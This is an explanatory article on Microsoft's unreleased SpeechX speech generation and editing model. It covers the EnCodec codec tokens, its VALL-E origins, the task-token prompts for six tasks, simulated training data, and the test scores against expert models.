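# SpeechX, Microsoft's unreleased 2023 model for generating and editing speech

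## Speech as tokens: the codec and the VALL-E model behind SpeechX

SpeechX is a research model from Microsoft that generates and edits speech. Given a text and a few seconds of someone talking, it reads the text aloud in that person's voice. It can also change the words in an existing recording, remove background noise, isolate one of two overlapping voices, or remove the speech and keep the background. In *SpeechX*, Wang, Thakker and colleagues (2023) chose the X to stand for "transformation", since most of these tasks alter an existing recording. Microsoft has published their paper and audio samples, but not the model.

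The SpeechX paper has ten authors, eight at Microsoft in Redmond and two at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. The first author, Xiaofei Wang, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 14 August 2023 and revised it in June 2024. It appeared in volume 32 of the journal *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing* in 2024. Four of the ten had also worked on VALL-E, the text-to-speech model that Microsoft presented in January 2023. SpeechX extends VALL-E, and both models turn sound into a string of symbols and predict those symbols much as a text model predicts words.

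### From sound wave to tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that trace the sound wave from instant to instant. At 24,000 numbers a second, three seconds of speech come to 72,000 of them, and in ordinary 16-bit audio each number can take any of 65,536 values. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, the paper that introduced VALL-E, give both figures of this kind as reasons not to generate raw audio directly: the sequence is too long, and every step offers too many choices. (Two different Wangs lead the two papers, Chengyi Wang for VALL-E and Xiaofei Wang for SpeechX.)

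A neural codec gets around both problems. Codecs compress audio for storage or transmission and rebuild it at the other end; MP3 is a familiar one. A neural codec does this with trained networks instead of hand-designed signal processing. VALL-E and SpeechX both use EnCodec, which Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, developed at Meta. It has three parts:

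- An encoder shortens the waveform in four steps, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8. Every 320 samples become one frame, which makes 75 frames a second, each covering about 13 milliseconds. A frame at this stage is a vector of 128 numbers, as *EnCodecMAE* (2023) notes in its summary of the design.
- A quantizer swaps each vector for the closest match in a fixed list, a codebook. From then on the codec needs only the position of that match in the list. These position numbers are the acoustic tokens.
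- A decoder looks the entries up again and turns them back into sound.

Meta trained the three parts together so that the output audio would resemble the input. The training audio included clean speech, noisy speech, music and everyday sounds. SpeechX needs this variety because its tokens have to represent background noise, such as a passing car, as well as voices.

A single codebook would have to be impractically large. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which describes the earlier codec that introduced this kind of quantizer to neural audio compression, gives an example. At 6,000 bits a second and 75 frames a second, the codec has 80 bits for each frame. A single codebook that used all 80 would need 2<sup>80</sup> entries, around a million billion billion. Eight codebooks of 10 bits each need 1,024 entries apiece, or 8,192 in all.

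The eight lists do not split the frame into eight parts. Each one corrects the error left by the lists before it. If *y* is the frame's vector and *Q<sub>i</sub>* picks the nearest entry in codebook *i*, the procedure runs:

*r*<sub>0</sub> = *y*, and then *r<sub>i</sub>* = *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) for *i* = 1 to 8.

The decoder receives the sum of the eight chosen entries. This is similar to giving a length as 4 metres plus 30 centimetres plus 7 centimetres, except that the codec learns its units from data. The entries run from coarse to fine because the first codebook approximates the whole vector, while the eighth approximates only the small error that remains. Training strengthens this order because the developers varied the number of active codebooks from batch to batch but always kept the earliest ones, which therefore had to produce recognisable sound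 on their own.

Listening tests bear this out. Défossez and colleagues asked people to rate compressed clips from 1 to 100, and got these averages for clean speech:

| Codebooks in use | Bits per second | Listener score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 49 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 67 |
| 8 | 6,000 | 83 |
| 16 | 12,000 | 91 |
| Uncompressed original | – | 96 |

Going from two codebooks to four adds about nine points per codebook, but going from eight to sixteen adds less than one. VALL-E and SpeechX both use eight, which keeps the number of tokens manageable but loses some sound quality.

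A codec's bit rate is frames per second × codebooks × log<sub>2</sub>(codebook size), as *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) sets out. For the SpeechX settings, that is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the uncompressed 16-bit signal. A three-second clip becomes 3 × 75 = 225 frames, or 225 × 8 = 1,800 tokens. Eight tokens per frame is still a lot to predict, and codec designers have since tried to use fewer. Microsoft's *SLT2024 Panel* (2025), a set of slides, lists a single codebook and a low token rate among the properties of newer codecs.

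### Text-to-speech as token prediction

Before VALL-E, most text-to-speech systems worked in two steps. One network turned the text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time. A second network turned the spectrogram into a waveform. The first step was a regression problem, in which the network output continuous values and training pushed them towards those of a real recording.

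VALL-E predicts EnCodec tokens where earlier systems predicted a spectrogram. For each token, it assigns a probability to each of 1,024 codes, much as a language model does when predicting the next word in a sentence. Its inputs are the text, as a sequence of phonemes (the sound units of a language), and the tokens of a short recording of the speaker. Training maximises the probability *p*(*C* | *x*, *C̃*), where *x* is the phoneme sequence, *C̃* is the recording's tokens and *C* is the tokens of the new speech, a grid with eight codes per frame. One network predicts the first layer of the grid in order, another predicts the remaining seven, and EnCodec's decoder converts the tokens to audio. Because the first network samples from its probabilities, the same sentence can come out with a different pace or emphasis each time.

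The aim was zero-shot text-to-speech, which means generating speech in the voice of a person absent from the training data, using only a short recording of them. Earlier systems represented the voice as a fixed-length list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google built a well-known system of this kind, described in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They trained a network on 18,000 speakers to judge whether two recordings came from the same person, then used its 256-number output to control the voice of a separate speech synthesizer.

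Training a network that way encourages it to keep whatever distinguishes speakers and drop the rest. Jia and colleagues found that their system reproduced the gender and pitch range of new voices but lost finer traits, such as a person's characteristic rhythm and intonation. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real speaker, listeners rated its speech 4.22 for voices in the synthesizer's training data and 3.28 for new ones. The embedding isn't responsible for all of that gap, because the voice network was trained only on North American accents and most speakers in this test were British.

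VALL-E takes in the enrollment clip, the short recording that identifies the voice, as tokens rather than as a summary of the voice. A three-second clip supplies 1,800 of them. The model learns to copy voices in training, when the first network is given stretches of 10 to 20 seconds from one narrator and has to predict each token from the phonemes and the tokens so far. Because the narrator stays the same throughout a stretch, good predictions continue in the same voice. To clone a new speaker, the user supplies the clip and its transcript along with the new text. The model then treats the clip's tokens as the opening of an utterance and continues from there, without any change to its weights.

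This works only if the tokens preserve the speaker's voice. Some other ways of turning speech into symbols discard it. HuBERT, a model that learns speech units without transcripts, mostly captures what a person says, not who is speaking. EnCodec is designed to rebuild the original sound, so its tokens have to preserve the voice, and they also preserve the room's acoustics and the speaker's mood. Chengyi Wang and colleagues found that when a clip had an echo or an angry tone, the speech generated from it did too.

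The researchers measured the voice match by speaker similarity (SIM), the cosine similarity between numerical voice profiles of two recordings. A higher score means the voices are more alike. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, VALL-E scored 0.580. YourTTS, the strongest earlier system, which used speaker embeddings, scored 0.337, and pairs of real recordings of one person scored 0.754. VALL-E also had far more training data than YourTTS, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method. A second test showed that VALL-E takes the voice from the clip and the words from the phonemes. When the researchers withheld the clip from the network that predicts the first layer, similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the word error rate (WER), the share of words a speech recognizer gets wrong, stayed at 5.9%.

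SIM also relies on a fixed-length voice profile, so it may miss the details such profiles lose. Human ratings fill some of the gap. Listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the real speaker at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for YourTTS and 4.5 for genuine recordings, though the test used only 40 sentences.

VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and it did worse on accented speakers. *VALL-E 2* (2024), published after SpeechX, reports that the model's successor generates tokens more stably and produces speech on a par with human recordings on two standard datasets.

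### 60,000 hours of audiobooks

Treating speech generation as language modelling works well only with a large amount of recorded speech. Earlier text-to-speech systems were trained on at most about 600 hours, much of it clean studio audio. VALL-E was trained on LibriLight, which SpeechX also uses. *Libri-Light* (Kahn, Rivière and colleagues, 2019) introduced this collection, which draws on LibriVox's free English audiobooks and contains over 60,000 hours from 7,439 speakers, an average of about eight hours each.

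LibriLight's makers wanted to study speech recognition with little or no labelled data, so they released it without transcripts, which a text-to-speech model needs for training. The VALL-E team trained a speech recognizer on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech recordings and used it to transcribe the rest. The SpeechX team also used machine-made transcripts. Some of these transcripts contain mistakes. The idea was that the variety of voices would outweigh them, and the VALL-E results suggest it did. *Libriheavy* (2023) later provided cleaner transcripts by matching about 50,000 hours of the same audio to the text of the original books, but it came out a month after the first SpeechX paper.

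Two choices Kahn and colleagues made in building LibriLight affect how to interpret the later tests. They removed every speaker who appears in LibriSpeech's development and test sets, so training on LibriLight does not expose a model to the voices used to compare VALL-E and SpeechX. They also removed files with more than one speaker, leaving recordings of one person reading a book, without conversation or overlapping talk.

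### What was missing in mid-2023

VALL-E could generate speech in a new voice, but it could not repair or edit a recording. It worked from left to right, without access to what came after a gap, so a replacement phrase in mid-sentence might not connect smoothly with the words that followed.

Other models could fill a gap in a recording using the sound on both sides of it. *A³T* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) hides part of a spectrogram and learns to restore it from the text and the surrounding sound. To edit a sentence, the user changes the text and the model refills the affected stretch. One version was trained on only 24 hours of speech from a single speaker, and the other on 44 hours from 109 speakers. Meta's *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to 60,000 hours of audiobooks. It could also edit speech, and it outperformed VALL-E at VALL-E's own task, with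 a word error rate of 1.9% against 5.9% and a speaker similarity of 0.681 against 0.580.

This approach handled noise poorly. Voicebox can remove a short noise, such as a dog's bark, by deleting the affected stretch and regenerating it to match the clean speech on either side. A steady hum through the whole recording leaves no clean speech to match, and Le and colleagues state that their model cannot remove one. Editing has a related problem. Blanking out a phrase also removes the background sound under it from the model's input, so the new audio can at best resemble the original background. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the editing models of the time as limited to clean speech.

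They also found no generative speech model that could do target speaker extraction, which means isolating one person's voice from a recording in which people talk over each other. Conventional tools could do this and remove noise, but each task typically needed an expert model built for it alone. Few of these tools could use a transcript, even though knowing the words ought to help in recovering speech from noise.

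The SpeechX team wanted one model that could perform all these tasks, handle noisy input, and be extended to new tasks without a redesign. They started from VALL-E even though Voicebox had better scores. Voicebox needs a separate model to predict how long each sound should last, whereas VALL-E determines length as it generates tokens one by one. The team judged that this simpler design would adapt more easily to tasks with such varied inputs and outputs.

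## How one model is told to do six tasks

SpeechX keeps VALL-E's two networks and its codec but changes what goes into them. Every task, from reading a text aloud to erasing a voice, uses a text prompt (a sequence of phonemes) and an acoustic prompt (a sequence of acoustic tokens). A few extra symbols in the acoustic prompt, called task tokens, select the task. The output is always a new grid of acoustic tokens, which the codec turns into sound.

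### From the two prompts to sound

English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, so SpeechX converts text to phonemes with *g2p_en*, a free tool on PyPI by Kyubyong Park and Jongseok Kim. The tool spells out numbers and looks words up in a pronouncing dictionary. It uses the part of speech to choose between the two pronunciations of a word like "refuse", and a small neural network predicts the pronunciation of words the dictionary lacks. "Cats" becomes K, AE1, T, S, where the digit marks the stress on the vowel. EnCodec's encoder converts the input audio into acoustic tokens.

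The autoregressive model then generates the first layer of the output, one frame after another. Each prediction draws on the text prompt, the acoustic prompt and the first-layer tokens generated so far. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues train it to minimise this loss:

*L*<sub>AR</sub> = − Σ<sub>*t* = 1…*N*</sub> log *P*(*o*<sub>*t*,1</sub> | *T*, *A*, *o*<sub>1…*t*−1,1</sub> ; *θ*<sub>AR</sub>)

- *T* is the text prompt and *A* is the acoustic prompt, including any task tokens.
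- *N* is the number of frames in the output, and *t* counts through them.
- *o*<sub>*t*,1</sub> is the correct first-layer token at frame *t*, one of 1,024 possible codes.
- *o*<sub>1…*t*−1,1</sub> stands for the first-layer tokens of all earlier frames.
- *θ*<sub>AR</sub> stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts.
- *P* is the probability that the network gives to the correct token.

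The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty per token is 6.93 if the network gives all 1,024 codes equal probability, and 0.69 if it gives the correct code a 50% chance. The sum adds these penalties over the whole recording.

The non-autoregressive model fills in layers 2 to 8. It completes a whole layer in one pass, so it runs seven times. Its loss has the same form:

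*L*<sub>NAR</sub> = − Σ<sub>*l* = 2…8</sub> log *P*(*O<sub>l</sub>* | *T*, *A*, *O*<sub>1…*l*−1</sub> ; *θ*<sub>NAR</sub>)

Here *l* is the layer number, *O<sub>l</sub>* is the full row of tokens in that layer, *O*<sub>1…*l*−1</sub> is every layer below it, and *θ*<sub>NAR</sub> is the second network's weights, which are the same for all seven layers. Before each pass, the model converts the tokens it already has into vectors and adds up the vectors for each frame, so its input stays the same length however many layers are complete. When the grid is full, EnCodec's decoder rebuilds the waveform.

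This division comes from VALL-E and saves a great deal of computation. Five seconds of speech has 375 frames, which take 375 autoregressive steps and seven further passes. Generating every token in turn would take 3,000 steps. Chengyi Wang and colleagues kept autoregressive generation for the first layer because people speak at very different speeds, which makes the length of a new recording hard to predict. The first network generates frames until it produces an end symbol, which also sets the length of the other layers.

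### An enrollment clip without a transcript

The first loss contains the main change from VALL-E. VALL-E treats the enrollment clip as the opening of its own output, so its text prompt has to cover both the clip and the new sentence. If the clip is of someone saying "good morning" and the user wants "the train is late" in that voice, VALL-E needs the phonemes of "good morning, the train is late", along with the clip's tokens as the part already spoken.

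In SpeechX, the clip goes into *A* and the text prompt contains only "the train is late", so the user no longer has to transcribe the clip. To train the model for this, the team paired each text-to-speech example with a separate clip of the same speaker.

Dropping the transcript is convenient for text-to-speech, but a separate acoustic prompt matters more for the other tasks. VALL-E's output keeps the acoustics of the clip, but when the recording is a separate input, the output can differ from it in any way the training examples demonstrate. For instance, it can be the same sentence with the noise removed, or only the noise.

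### Six tasks and their prompts

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues define each task by the contents of its two prompts and the desired output. In the table, italics mark the special symbols, and a plus sign means that one sequence follows another.

| Task | Text prompt | Acoustic prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | Transcript (optional) | *noise-suppression token* + noisy speech | The speech without the noise |
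| Speech removal | Transcript (optional) | *speech-removal token* + noisy speech | The background sound without the speech |
| Target speaker extraction | Transcript of the wanted speaker (optional) | enrollment clip + *extraction token* + overlapping voices | The wanted speaker alone |
| Zero-shot text-to-speech | Text to read aloud | enrollment clip | New speech in the clip's voice |
| Clean speech editing | Edited transcript | speech before the passage + *start marker* + *mask* + *end marker* + speech after it | The whole recording with the new words |
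| Background-preserving editing | Edited transcript | noisy speech before the passage + *start marker* + the noisy passage itself + *end marker* + noisy speech after it | The whole recording with the new words and the original background |

Noise suppression and speech removal can start from the same recording and the same text. Only the task token at the front of the prompt then determines whether the model outputs the voice or everything except the voice. In target speaker extraction, the token also separates the three-second enrollment clip from the mixture that follows. Text-to-speech has no task token, so the model reads the text aloud when the prompt contains only a clip.

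Text is optional for tasks where the recording already contains the words. A transcript can still help the model recover a word covered by noise, and Microsoft's demo page describes text input for noise suppression as optional, "but it helps". The user must supply text for text-to-speech and both kinds of editing, because nothing else in the input specifies the new words.

The two kinds of editing differ in whether the model receives the passage to be changed. In a clean recording, that passage contains only the words the user wants to replace, so SpeechX substitutes a single mask symbol for it. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues give as an advantage of this format that the mask is the same whatever the passage's length, so the model can give the new words a natural length.

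In a noisy recording, the passage being edited also contains background sound, such as music or an engine, that should remain after the edit. A mask would hide that sound, so background-preserving editing leaves the passage in the prompt. This makes the task harder because each token describes a mixture of voice and background, and the model has to replace the voice while keeping the background.

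In all six tasks, SpeechX generates its output from scratch rather than subtracting noise from the original waveform or pasting a new phrase into the old file. Even the words on either side of an edit are newly generated tokens, which the model was trained to keep close to the originals.

### A worked edit: from "these twenty years" to "thirty nine years"

In one noisy recording on Microsoft's demo page, a reader says "she has been dead these twenty years", a line from Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. The edited version is "she has been dead thirty nine years". Microsoft bolds only "thirty nine", so the passage to replace is "these twenty", without "years".

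The text prompt is the entire new sentence, written in phonemes, including the words that do not change. For example, "dead" becomes D, EH1, D, and "nine" becomes N, AY1, N. The prompt contains no phonemes for "these twenty".

For the acoustic prompt, suppose that the recording lasts 2.4 seconds and that "these twenty" runs from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. (These timings are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) EnCodec turns the recording into 180 frames, and the prompt then consists of:

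1. 90 frames of "she has been dead" with the background noise
2. the start marker
3. 45 frames of "these twenty" with the noise
4. the end marker
5. 45 frames of "years" with the noise

The autoregressive model generates the first layer of tokens for the new sentence from beginning to end. It reproduces "she has been dead", generates "thirty nine" in the same voice over the same noise, and finishes with "years". If the new phrase lasts as long as the old one, this layer has 180 tokens. The non-autoregressive model adds seven more layers, or 1,260 tokens, and EnCodec's decoder converts all 1,440 tokens into 57,600 audio samples. The result should be one continuous recording in which the reader says "thirty nine" and the background noise continues.

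"These twenty" and "thirty nine" both have three syllables, so the new words fit into the old space. The format seems to suit edits like this, because the target output combines the new speech with the noise from the original passage, and that noise is only as long as the passage was. The paper mentions flexible length only for clean editing and gives no rule for a replacement much longer than the original.

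The user also has to supply the position of the markers. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues expect this to be easy in practice, because a speech recognizer can transcribe the recording, the user can correct the transcript, and the changed words show where the markers belong. In their own tests they used the exact positions, so the scores do not reflect any errors a recognizer would make in locating a word.

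### Training on simulated recordings

Training requires pairs of recordings, one for the prompt and one for the correct output. Such pairs are rare because nobody can record the same moment both with and without background noise. The team made them from LibriLight's audiobooks by damaging good recordings and using the originals as the correct outputs.

For noise suppression and speech removal, Microsoft's researchers added noise from the Deep Noise Suppression challenge, a public competition, to recordings of speech. The speech-to-noise ratio varied at random from −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, to 20 decibels, where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. The same mixture can serve both tasks, with the clean speech as the target output for noise suppression and the noise as the target output for speech removal. For target speaker extraction,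 the researchers laid a second reader's voice over the first, over the same range of ratios. Each reader had recorded alone, so the overlaps lack the interruptions and shared room sound of a real conversation.

To make the editing examples, the team took a genuine recording, cut out between 10% and 70% of it, and spliced in other speech by the same person. The spliced version is the recording to be edited, and the genuine one is the correct result. The model learns to edit by undoing splices, and its target is always speech that a person really produced. The cutting points give the exact positions for the start and end markers. For background-preserving editing, the team added noise to the spliced recording and used the original speech with the same noise as the correct result.

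The text prompts came from machine-made transcripts, for which the team used an off-the-shelf recognizer built with the Kaldi toolkit.

Both networks are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and have the same dimensions as VALL-E's. Each has 12 layers with 16 attention heads, an internal width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 4,096. This gives each network about 150 million weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors.

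Training had two stages:

- For the first 400,000 steps the model practised only zero-shot text-to-speech, to acquire a basic ability to speak. The paper calls the result a VALL-E checkpoint, though it differs slightly from the original VALL-E because it learned with separate enrollment clips.
- For the next 400,000 steps it practised all six tasks. The team added the task tokens at this point, with random starting values, and drew the task for each step at random with equal probability.

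Equal sampling gives each task about 67,000 steps in the second stage. Text-to-speech still accounts for well over half of the 800,000 steps overall, because it was the only task in the first stage. For tasks where text is optional, the team left it out half the time, so about a quarter of the second-stage steps had no text prompt. Those steps were the model's only practice at working from sound alone. The team also trained a version on all six tasks from the start for 800,000 steps, but it made more word errors than the two-stage version.

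### Adding a seventh task

The designers' method for adding a task is to define a prompt format with a new task token, prepare matching pairs of input and output, and continue training from the existing model. The network keeps its structure and existing weights, and only the new token's vector starts from random values.

Echo removal would be a natural task to add. The acoustic prompt would be an echo-removal token followed by speech recorded in an echoing room, and the output would be the same speech without the echo. Adding artificial echo to audiobooks would supply the training pairs. Transcription would be harder to add because SpeechX can output only acoustic tokens, not text.

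Xiaofei Wang and colleagues did not add a seventh task to the finished model. The closest they came was the second training stage, which added five tasks to a text-to-speech model. Two months after the first SpeechX paper, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested adding tasks to a trained model more directly in *UniAudio*. Their model also selects tasks with special tokens, but it covers music, singing and sound effects as well as speech. They trained it on seven tasks together, then added four more through further training, including echo removal and speech editing. It matched or beat earlier systems on most of the eleven tasks. This success supports the approach, but UniAudio is a larger model trained on 165,000 hours of audio, so SpeechX might not extend as well.

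Adding a task to a shared model does not guarantee that the model does it well. *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), a review that covers SpeechX, points out that such models are not automatically specialised for the demands of extraction, which include picking the right speaker, responding quickly and staying faithful to the original signal.

Task tokens have remained in use. *UniTok-Audio* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to switch a single model between five tasks, including target speaker extraction and voice conversion. Other developers have replaced the tokens with ordinary language. *Ming-UniAudio* (2025), from Ant Group's Inclusion AI, describes an editing model that takes a written instruction and finds the passage to change, whereas a SpeechX user has to choose one of six fixed formats and mark where the passage starts and ends.

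## What the tests showed, task by task

SpeechX made fewer word errors than the expert model in every task where the researchers compared the two, but in noise suppression and target speaker extraction it had the correct transcript, which the expert lacked. Without the transcript, SpeechX did slightly worse than the expert in noise suppression and about equally well in extraction.

### Test recordings and metrics

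Xiaofei Wang and colleagues made all their test material from LibriSpeech's "test-clean" recordings, in clips of 4 to 10 seconds. For text-to-speech, SpeechX read a clip's transcript aloud. The enrollment clip was three seconds of another recording by the same person. For the other tasks, the team altered the clips much as it had altered the training recordings, but with milder settings. The noise came from a different public collection, MUSAN. The speech-to-noise ratio ranged from 0 to 20 decibels, as did the ratio between the two voices in speaker extraction. In the editing tests, the replaced stretch made up 10% to 50% of the clip, and the model had to restore the correct words using the original transcript.

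All the metrics are automatic. Besides WER and SIM, the team used three:

- DNSMOS is a neural network's estimate of how listeners would rate a recording's quality, from 1 to 5. Its developers trained it on human ratings, and it needs no clean original for comparison.
- PESQ compares the output with the clean original, so it penalises any departure from it. In these tests, an untouched clean recording scores 4.64.
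- Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) measures how much the spectra of two sounds differ; lower is better. The team used it in speech removal to compare the recovered background with the noise they had added.

DNSMOS does not focus on intelligibility (*Enhancing Intelligibility for Generative Target Speech Extraction via Joint Optimization*, 2025), so a recording can sound clean and score well even if some of its words are wrong.

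### Scores against the expert models

The expert models were VALL-E for text-to-speech, A³T for both kinds of editing, DCCRN for noise suppression and VoiceFilter for speaker extraction. The team trained DCCRN on Microsoft's internal data and tuned it to help speech recognition. They used public implementations of A³T and VoiceFilter, and had no expert model for speech removal.

| Task and metric | Unprocessed | Expert | SpeechX with text | SpeechX without text |
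|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, WER (%) | 1.71 | 5.90 | 4.66 | – |
| Text-to-speech, SIM | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – |
| Clean editing, WER (%) | 38.29 | 17.17 | 5.63 | – |
| Clean editing, SIM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.76 | – |
| Background-preserving editing, WER (%) | 42.48 | 32.17 | 13.95 | – |
| Background-preserving editing, SIM | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.65 | – |
| Noise suppression, WER (%) | 3.29 | 6.39 | 2.48 | 6.76 |
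| Noise suppression, DNSMOS | 2.42 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Noise suppression, PESQ | 1.93 | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Speaker extraction, WER (%) | 12.55 | 5.09 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Speaker extraction, DNSMOS | 3.04 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 3.01 |
| Speaker extraction, PESQ | 2.27 | 2.90 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| Speech removal, MCD | 12.57 | – | – | 3.05 |

In the text-to-speech rows, "unprocessed" means the real recording of the sentence.

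In text-to-speech, SpeechX improves modestly on VALL-E. It makes about a fifth fewer word errors and matches the speaker's voice about equally well. The team did not compare SpeechX with Voicebox, which had already outperformed VALL-E in Meta's own tests.

SpeechX has its largest lead in editing. The unprocessed clips score badly because they contain the wrong words, and SpeechX corrects most of them. A³T is a weak baseline because the versions its developers described were trained on far less speech, so the gap reflects data as well as design. SpeechX makes slightly more errors in clean editing than in text-to-speech. The team suggests this is because some clips had less than three seconds of original speech left after the cut, which gave the model little of the voice to copy.

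In background-preserving editing, SpeechX gets about one word in seven wrong. The scores measure only the words and the voice, so the evidence that the background survives comes from demo samples and two pairs of spectrograms, which show the noise continuing through the edited passage. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call for a metric for background preservation.

In speech removal, the output is much closer to the true background than the input was. The team did not run a speech recognizer on these recordings, so the score does not show whether any words remain audible.

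### The advantage of having the transcript

Word error rate counts the words that differ from the reference transcript, and in the enhancement tests SpeechX had that transcript as its text prompt. It could therefore have beaten both expert models, DCCRN and VoiceFilter, without using the words in the recording. When it reads sentences aloud from text, its error rate is 4.66%, lower than DCCRN's 6.39% and VoiceFilter's 5.09%. But SpeechX also uses the recording, since its error rates are lower still when it has both the recording and the transcript.

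Without the transcript, SpeechX's error rate in noise suppression rises to 6.76%. That is higher than DCCRN's and about twice the 3.29% for the unprocessed noisy clips. DCCRN also makes the speech harder to recognize. The team had chosen a recognizer that handles noise well, but it evidently has more trouble with the distortions that both models introduce. Someone who only wants a machine transcript of recordings like these would get fewer errors by leaving the noise in.

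In speaker extraction, overlapping voices confuse the recognizer. Without a transcript, SpeechX cuts the error rate from 12.55% to 5.00%, about the same as VoiceFilter. But its DNSMOS score is 3.01, well below VoiceFilter's 3.39 and no better than the untouched mixture's 3.04. With a transcript, SpeechX scores 3.46 and beats VoiceFilter, which contradicts Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' statement that it trails the expert models on DNSMOS.

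The researchers publish scores with and without a transcript, and describe the error rates without one as comparable to the expert models'. Their claim that SpeechX performs better at enhancement depends on having the transcript, which is realistic for an audiobook or a scripted video but not for a live call.

*Metis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a speech model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, reports a similar effect. In speaker extraction, adding the transcript cut the model's word error rate from 5.90% to 2.70%. The speakers' clean recordings scored 4.27%, so the recognizer transcribed the text-guided output more accurately than the real speech. Such a score partly measures how clearly a model pronounces text it was given.

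Other generative models have the same weakness when they work from sound alone. *Geneses* (2026) describes one that improved perceived quality but had a slightly higher word error rate than a conventional method on speech with background noise.

### What shared training contributed

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also trained single-task models to test whether learning six tasks together helps. Each model started from the same VALL-E checkpoint as SpeechX and was trained on one task for 400,000 steps.

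| Task and metric | Trained on this task | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression, WER (%) | 4.21 | 2.48 |
| Speaker extraction, WER (%) | 3.97 | 2.53 |
| Clean editing, WER (%) | 5.57 | 5.63 |
| Background-preserving editing, WER (%) | 12.18 | 13.95 |
| Speech removal, MCD | 3.04 | 3.05 |

The shared model improved on noise suppression and extraction even though it spent only about a sixth as many training steps on each. According to the team, text-to-speech and editing teach the model to produce clear words from text, which helps when a noisy recording comes with a transcript. The shared model's scores on those two tasks were measured with a transcript, so they don't show a benefit without one. The shared model did worse on background-preserving editing.

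The researchers also added the tasks in groups. When they added noise suppression and speech removal to text-to-speech and editing, the error rate rose from 5.79% to 6.91% in clean editing but fell from 13.80% to 13.23% in background-preserving editing. Adding speaker extraction then reversed both changes. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Other teams have also had mixed results from joint training. *Generative Pre-training for Speech with Flow Matching* (2023) reports that it improved enhancement but worsened text-to-speech and voice separation. In *LLaSE-G1* (2025), single-task and multi-task versions scored almost the same on speaker extraction, at 3.72 and 3.70 for overall quality on headset recordings. In *dots.tts.edit* (2026), joint training cut a speech editor's errors on difficult text edits from 15.42% to 14.45%, but a version specialised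 in prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, hit its pitch targets more accurately.

Starting from the VALL-E checkpoint helped more clearly. Compared with training SpeechX on all six tasks from the beginning, it lowered the word error rate from 5.40% to 4.66% in text-to-speech and from 8.10% to 5.63% in clean editing. Word error rates also fell in the other tasks where they were measured.

The team also tried replacing phonemes with word pieces, the common letter sequences that text models use. The error rate rose from 4.66% to 8.25% in text-to-speech and from 5.63% to 7.44% in clean editing, while noise suppression and extraction improved slightly. The researchers suspect that errors in their machine-made training transcripts caused the decline. A word piece is longer than a phoneme and so more likely to contain a transcription mistake, which matters most when the text is the only source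 of the words.

### The codec's ceiling

SpeechX can sound no better than EnCodec's decoder allows. To measure this limit, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues passed recordings through the codec and back with no other processing:

| Recording | WER (%) | DNSMOS | PESQ | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 1.71 | 3.22 | 4.64 | 1.00 |
| Clean speech after EnCodec | 1.81 | 2.97 | 2.69 | 0.81 |
| Noisy speech | 3.29 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 0.95 |
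| Noisy speech after EnCodec | 5.08 | 2.19 | 1.63 | 0.75 |

The expert models for enhancement do not use a codec, so EnCodec does not limit their scores. In noise suppression, DCCRN had a PESQ of 3.52. SpeechX scored 2.24, with a practical ceiling of 2.69, the score of clean speech after EnCodec. Its DNSMOS of 3.05 was slightly above that of clean speech after EnCodec. The PESQ figures probably exaggerate the audible damage. The team heard only a slight loss of quality and noted that EnCodec is not trained for what PESQ measures.

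The codec also explains part of the poor result in text-free noise suppression. Encoding and decoding noisy speech, even without trying to remove the noise, raises the word error rate from 3.29% to 5.08%. In text-to-speech, however, the voice match of 0.58 is far below the codec's 0.81, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

*Speech LM Journey at Microsoft*, a set of slides by SpeechX co-author Jinyu Li, gives another measure of what the codes lose. The phoneme error rate was 12.83% with codec input and 9.61% with filterbank features, which are continuous measurements of energy in different frequency bands. Newer codecs still have this problem. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) found that even the best codec it compared damaged the phonetic content of speech in heavy noise.

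### Conditions the tests left out

No human listeners rated SpeechX's output, although the VALL-E team had used human raters. All the noisy and overlapping recordings were artificial mixtures, and all the training and test speech was in English. None of the editing tests used edit points found by a speech recognizer.

*SeamlessEdit* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study of editing in noise, suggests why listening tests matter. In it, 30 people rated edits from 1 to 5. Words inserted by VoiceCraft, which like SpeechX predicts codec tokens, averaged 4.23 for naturalness in clean recordings and 2.93 in noisy ones. The study's own system, which separates the voice from the background, edits the voice and then adds the background back, scored 3.78 in noise. The paper discusses SpeechX but does not test it. Outside researchers cannot run SpeechX on their own recordings because they have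 no access to the model.

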